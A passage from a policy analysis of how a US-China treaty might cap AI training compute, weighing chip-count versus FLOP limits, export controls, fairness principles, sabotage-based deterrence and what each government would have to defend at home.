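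Requiring both operators to cut by the same percentage favors whichever is ahead, even though it sounds fair. An American operator that cuts its cluster to 15,400 B200s gives up about 96% of its computing power. If the Chinese operator also gives up 96%, the American lead stays at 14 to 1. The Chinese operator could not match the American cut in absolute terms, because the American operator would remove almost 14 times as much computing power as the Chinese cluster contains.

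China could also dispute the starting point. Suppose its largest cluster would hold 500,000 H100-equivalents (an invented figure) without export controls. Beijing could then say it had lost 86% of its computing power before the talks began. A 96% cut from 500,000 would leave it about 24,700 Ascends, seven times as many as the same cut from 70,000.

Equal security is probably the standard both governments care about most, and it is the hardest to turn into a number. The lower figure in the table takes the ten-to-one American lead that Moolenaar wants and applies it to a single cluster. That lead would give Washington time to respond if China broke the agreement. Beijing would ask how it could respond if the United States broke it, and would want at least parity. It would also want parity in total chip stocks, since an American government that left the agreement could join many legal clusters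 together. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told ChinaTalk that his worry about a race was the two countries being equally matched, so by his reasoning the parity that would reassure Beijing is dangerous.

Cecilia Albin and Daniel Druckman, who study justice in negotiations, sort the terms of agreements by four principles: equality, proportionality, compensation and need. In *Equality Matters* (2012), a study of agreements to end civil wars, they found that terms based on equality lasted longer, while the other principles had no such effect. A peace deal within one country is quite different from a chip treaty, but the finding gives negotiators a reason to prefer terms that both sides can call equal. They would still have to decide whether to equalise chips or computation.

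Franck thought states were more likely to respect a rule if its meaning was clear and it treated like cases alike. He distinguished "idiot rules", which are blunt and clear but sometimes give absurd results, from "sophist rules", which allow for circumstances but need an interpreter whom everyone trusts. A limit of 20,000 chips is an idiot rule, and it gives an absurd result when it stops a Chinese project but not an identical American one. A table of conversion factors is a sophist rule. Its interpreter under MIRI's draft treaty would be a council on which the United States and China each have a veto, which gives little assurance that everyone would trust its interpretations.

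A clause that allows China 49,500 chips and the United States 15,400 looks like a privilege for China. Counting every chip by its speed produces the same two limits on 2025 hardware, but it treats like cases alike, because the same rule covers a Chinese company with smuggled B200s and an American one with old H100s.

### Slowing down while keeping the controls

In September, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the best-known plan for slowing AI development while continuing to restrict China's chips. It has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Companies in democracies would then coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei argued that pacing development could give developers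 time for safety work while the United States kept its lead.

In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He expected these measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", in a passage quoted in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily, 2026). In November, he again called for coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei, 2026).

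Anthropic held this position before it called for a slowdown. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on the company's behalf that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. In January 2026 Amodei compared selling H200s to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

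From an American point of view, the slowdown and the chip controls fit together. If American laboratories slow down and Chinese ones don't, the American lead shrinks, and chip controls can offset some of that. The plan's appeal to Beijing is much less clear. China would benefit from a lower risk of an AI disaster, but it would be agreeing to slow down while already behind and while the United States worked to keep it behind.

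Chinese critics noticed this immediately. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator quoted by People's Daily, called it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation on pacing while restricting its chips to widen the American lead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington seeks it while restricting China's access to frontier compute (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*).

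In the Chinese government's brief reply, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would hamper AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). A day later, Guo said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone and called for a "just and equitable" global system with the United Nations as the main channel, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

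According to Stan, the commerce ministry replied more harshly, calling the essay further proof that the United States sought technological hegemony. Castillo and Chan instead say the ministry was answering American accusations about distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Their account fits better with the ministry's earlier statement in July, which called threats to punish Chinese companies for distillation a typical form of "AI hegemony", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026).

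None of these statements includes a request for a higher compute limit to make up for the controls. A Chinese negotiator would very likely argue for one, but this does not appear to be official policy yet.

### Whether a limit should make up for the controls

The argument for compensating China for the export controls is that a country should not profit from a handicap it imposed. The United States barred Chinese developers from buying Blackwell chips and pressed its allies to keep the best lithography machines out of China. If it then proposed a limit of 20,000 chips each, China would be left with less computing power because US policy had obliged its developers to use less efficient chips.

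The usual defence of an unequal limit is that the chip controls are lawful security policy, that states may generally decide what to sell to a rival, and that a limit on dangerous AI is not meant to settle old trade disputes. The claim that the controls are lawful rests largely on Washington's own judgement of what its security requires. When China challenged the controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, the United States replied that national security was not for the organisation to review.

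Even if US export controls are lawful, an unequal limit may not be legitimate. In English construction law, a customer who orders extra work generally can't collect penalties from the builder for the resulting delay, even if the contract allowed the order. The comparison is imperfect, because the United States and China have no contract and Washington is free not to offer one. But it suggests that a government can defend its export controls and still accept that a treaty should not add to their effect.

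An unequal limit has also become harder to justify on security grounds alone. When the Trump administration allowed H200 sales to China, it arranged for the US government to take a 25% cut, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision* (2026), but that payment does not make the chips less dangerous. Amodei's stated aim of widening the American lead also goes beyond preventing a particular danger, although he would answer that a Chinese lead is the danger.

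A better answer for Washington is that Chinese developers rely on Ascends partly because Beijing discouraged purchases of the H200 until July 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The figures for the reference job show how much of the gap H200s could close.

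| Reference job in 100 days | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 49,500 | 72 MW |
| H200, the best chip China can license | 39,000 | 47 MW |
| B200 | 15,400 | 31 MW |
| Share of the gap that H200s would close | 31% | 61% |

By this measure, the ban on Blackwells accounts for most of the gap in chips, while Chinese developers could close most of the gap in power by buying chips that Washington already licenses. They may be less free to do so than this suggests, since US licences seem to require most of the H200s to stay outside mainland China. The controls also held back Huawei's own chips. Still, a Chinese negotiator who blamed the whole gap on Washington would be exaggerating, particularly about electricity.

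The commerce ministry made that negotiator's job harder in July by stating that some Chinese models had already reached leading levels of capability, according to Xinhua. If so, an American negotiator could ask what disadvantage the treaty is supposed to correct, and add that distillation already gives Chinese developers some of the benefit of computation done in the United States. Castillo and Chan report that US agencies accused Chinese developers in September of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distill American models. The commerce ministry replied that many AI companies use the technique, and in July it said that American companies had distilled Chinese models.

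A more basic reply to the demand for compensation is that risk depends on the amount of computation, not on how hard it was to obtain. Other things being equal, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP on Ascends is as dangerous as one trained with the same amount on B200s, even though the Chinese run took more money and electricity.

This is right, so China could not reasonably ask to train with 2 × 10^26 FLOP on the grounds that its hardware costs twice as much. But the premise that danger depends on computation also counts against a plain limit on chips, which would stop a Chinese run at 40% of the reference job while an American developer completes the whole job, for reasons unrelated to danger. Anyone who uses this reply against unequal chip limits is in effect arguing for equal limits on FLOP.

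The premise also helps distinguish a higher cost from a prohibition, which the dispute tends to conflate. Without a limit, the controls only make the reference job more expensive for China, and a Chinese company can pay the difference. With a limit of 15,400 chips, the company could not finish the job in 100 days on Ascends, however much it spent. Washington can fairly refuse to refund the extra cost, but a treaty that turns that cost into a prohibition is much harder to justify.

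The objection to profiting from the controls and the view that only danger matters therefore both support allowing each country the same amount of computation for a training run. The two sides still disagree about everything outside the training limit, especially the total number of chips in each country. American planners want a lead in chips, and the controls help them keep it.

A working treaty would sharpen this remaining disagreement over export controls. If inspectors could verify that no Chinese cluster exceeded a performance cap, replacing 49,500 Ascends with 15,400 B200s would not make any single legal training run more dangerous. The controls would then serve other purposes, such as limiting China's total capacity, its military uses of AI and how quickly it could break out of the treaty using many sites. Those purposes may justify keeping the controls, but Washington would have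 to defend them on those grounds and could no longer say that they only prevent dangerous training.

### Throttling, denial and second place

Simon Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse permanent second place, so they conclude that Washington must be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual pacing deal. They propose that Washington give up throttling in return for pacing.

Their approach treats pressure on China as something to bargain with, whereas Amodei would keep the chip controls in place during the coordination. Bargaining gives Beijing a clearer reason to sign, since it could gain relief from the pressure as well as safety. But it also weakens the American side of the argument about fairness, because Washington can't easily maintain that a restriction was purely a matter of security if it can trade that restriction away for a concession. A threat to hold China back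 could also confirm the Chinese suspicion that pacing is really containment, unless Washington said at the start what would end the pressure.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject bargaining altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. They argue that AI does not suit the "count-and-cap" logic of arms control. Inspectors can count warheads, but the same AI model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign without any visible change in inventory. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude 4.7, an AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument.

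They also expect China to cheat. In their view, American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. They think China would want such a treaty because it is behind and slowing everyone else would help it catch up. They therefore want the United States to deny China computing power unilaterally, through controls on hardware, software, cloud access and skilled workers.

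The point about use is correct, and is why a FLOP limit needs inspectors inside data centres. The claim that computing power is not amenable to inspections or ceilings is too strong. Dodge and Hochberg want strict controls on the chips "already in the wild", which would require officials to find out how many there are and who has them. A government that can track chips well enough to deny them has already done much of the counting a treaty would need. But denial does not require China's permission, which is an advantage if Beijing would never give it.

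Their worry about who benefits also has some support, because at several plausible levels a common cluster limit would restrain only the American side for years. But this is a reason to choose the level carefully, and a very low limit would restrain both countries.

Export controls also work for only a limited time. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the American advantage in key technologies has a half-life of five to ten years. Taken literally, that would leave 66% to 81% of the advantage after three years and 50% to 71% after five. Washington could therefore get more in exchange for relaxing the controls now than it could later. A government that expects AI to become decisive within five years might reasonably prefer to keep the controls, which is roughly Amodei's position.

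Beijing also has a reason to distrust compute thresholds themselves. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the American chip controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can steer AI by controlling computing power. Treaty limits on chips and FLOP come from the same idea. After years of being subject to the chip controls, Chinese officials may well see treaty limits as an extension of them.

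### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The two governments have agreed on very little about AI development. Before Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on AI's most dangerous risks. The consultant Paul Triolo expected talks to aim to settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Negotiators would need that definition before they could apply a training limit.

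The summit produced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a plan for a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. In *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, Prescott (2026) thought the governments and the AI industry had chosen ceremony over action, and that the summit might come to look like a fatal blunder.

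Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. This is Bessent's account, not a published text. The agreement he described also concerns how armies use AI, so a government can comply with it regardless of how many chips it owns.

| | September 2026, Washington | November 2026, Shenzhen |
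|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI incidents and further talks | AI in major military decisions |
| What the governments agreed to do | Communicate about incidents | Keep humans involved |
| Limit on chips, power or training | None reported | None reported |
| Inspections | None reported | None reported |

Neither agreement covers compute limits, and the chip controls continued despite both agreements. The American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day the two leaders met in Shenzhen. Bessent said that competition would not affect the military agreement, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

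The agreements could still be useful later. An incident channel would give inspectors somewhere to send urgent questions about a cluster. The leaders' wording may also matter. In September they agreed to build a relationship of "strategic stability based on respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to Beijing Review's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026). The phrase "strategic stability" dates from their May summit. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) describes it as a Chinese attempt to frame the whole relationship, including politics and economics as well as weapons.

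Either government could quote this language in a dispute over chips. An American negotiator could say that reciprocity means the same number for both countries, while a Chinese negotiator could say that fairness means the same computation, or that respect is incompatible with export controls. The wording therefore commits neither side to any of the four standards.

### Consent and sabotage

Under a treaty, China would have to agree to the number, the unit and the procedure for changing them. Albin and Druckman treat the fairness of how parties reach agreement as a separate kind of justice, which concerns whether each party has a fair hearing and is free to refuse. A government may accept a slightly unfavourable rule it helped write more readily than a better one its rival dictated.

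A deterrence trigger does not require any of this. Suppose Washington announced that it would sabotage any cluster, in either country, above 50 MW. The limit would be nominally equal but would catch the reference job only in China. Beijing could not contest the unit or ask for a revision when Huawei's chips improved. It could announce its own trigger, using whichever standard suited it. If Washington acted at 72 MW in China and Beijing at 31 MW in the United States, the two triggers would happen to allow equal computation, but neither government would be obliged to choose those numbers or keep them.

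Fairness still affects whether a trigger works. A government has reason to stay below one as long as

chance of sabotage × damage from sabotage > value of crossing the line

An unfair trigger raises the right-hand side, because the state that complies falls further behind. A Chinese developer that stopped at 20,000 Ascends while an American one ran 20,000 B200s would give up more than if both stopped at equal computation. The threat would have to be larger or more certain to keep it there. The developer would also have more reason to hide its chips or move them somewhere better protected. MAIM's defenders therefore have practical reasons, apart from fairness, to care about equal computation.

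Other countries would judge the sabotage too. The UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval, and training a model is hard to describe as an armed attack. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent a future weapon, the Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn it. A covert cyberattack that slowed a training run would be harder to classify and easier to deny, but an attacker that denied it would struggle to explain which rule the victim had broken.

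Consent and imposition can be hard to tell apart. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if one party obtained it by an unlawful threat of force, so China could challenge an inspection agreement it had signed to avoid missile strikes. The convention has no equivalent rule for economic pressure, so a deal signed to escape chip controls or throttling would be harder to challenge legally. It might be little more secure politically, though, if Chinese leaders saw it as surrender, as German politicians came to see the Treaty of Versailles.

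One advantage of imposing a limit is that the two sides don't have to agree on what is fair. If the danger were close and talks had failed, a government might decide that an unfair limit was better than none. The risk of error would then fall mostly on the side with less efficient chips, because its harmless projects would look larger to outside observers.

### What each government would have to defend at home

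Each way of writing the limit gives the two governments something different to explain.

| Limit | What Washington would have to defend | What Beijing would have to defend |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 chips each | Dismantling most of the largest American cluster | A cluster less than a third as fast as an American one |
| 15,400 and 49,500 chips | Allowing China three times as many chips | An official statement that Chinese chips are weaker |
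| 10^26 FLOP each | Chinese inspectors in American data centres | American inspectors in Chinese ones, with export controls still in force |
| Blackwells in exchange for a limit | Selling a rival some of Nvidia's best chips | Dependence on an American supplier |

An American president would find the second row very hard to defend, for the same reason that senators disliked the unequal launcher numbers in SALT I. Donald Trump has set a demanding standard by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", as Castillo and Chan report. The fourth row has also become harder to defend. After the scandal over Nvidia, Bessent said Trump had taken a "very firm line" on chips for China, according to AsiaOne.

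American voters may be more open to limits than their government is. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (García Herrero, 2026) concludes that neither government intends to slow down, but it cites a poll in which about two thirds of Americans opposed the construction of data centres. Local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A cap on the power of new clusters might therefore be popular in many places. But these voters mostly object to higher electricity bills and to data centres near their homes, and they might not support a treaty that let China use more than twice as much power per cluster.

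Beijing has fewer open critics to answer, but it still faces domestic pressure. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) described the Chinese government as facing economic problems at home and wanting to prevent new tariffs and export controls. Relief from export controls would be the most natural gain for it to show in return for accepting a limit. A treaty that left the controls in place could look like Chinese approval of them.

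Chinese leaders would also have to reconcile the treaty with what they have told the public. State media and commentators said that Washington wanted the September talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). To justify a larger chip allowance, Beijing would have to argue in detail that China is behind, using a conversion table in which a 910C counts for less than a third of a B200. Huawei, which promotes its systems as rivals to Nvidia's, would also be unlikely to welcome that table.

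A common FLOP limit would avoid both embarrassments, because each government could announce the same number without ranking anybody's chips. The conversion factors could go in a technical annex and be used to decide which clusters inspectors visit. Each government would instead have to defend the inspections. In Beijing, that might be harder than defending an unequal limit, because China would be letting Americans examine a chip industry that Washington has spent years trying to hold back. Any information about Huawei's yields, memory or software could help American officials design the next round of export controls. China would probably want a promise that the findings would not be used that way, which Washington would find difficult to make and even harder to prove it had kept.
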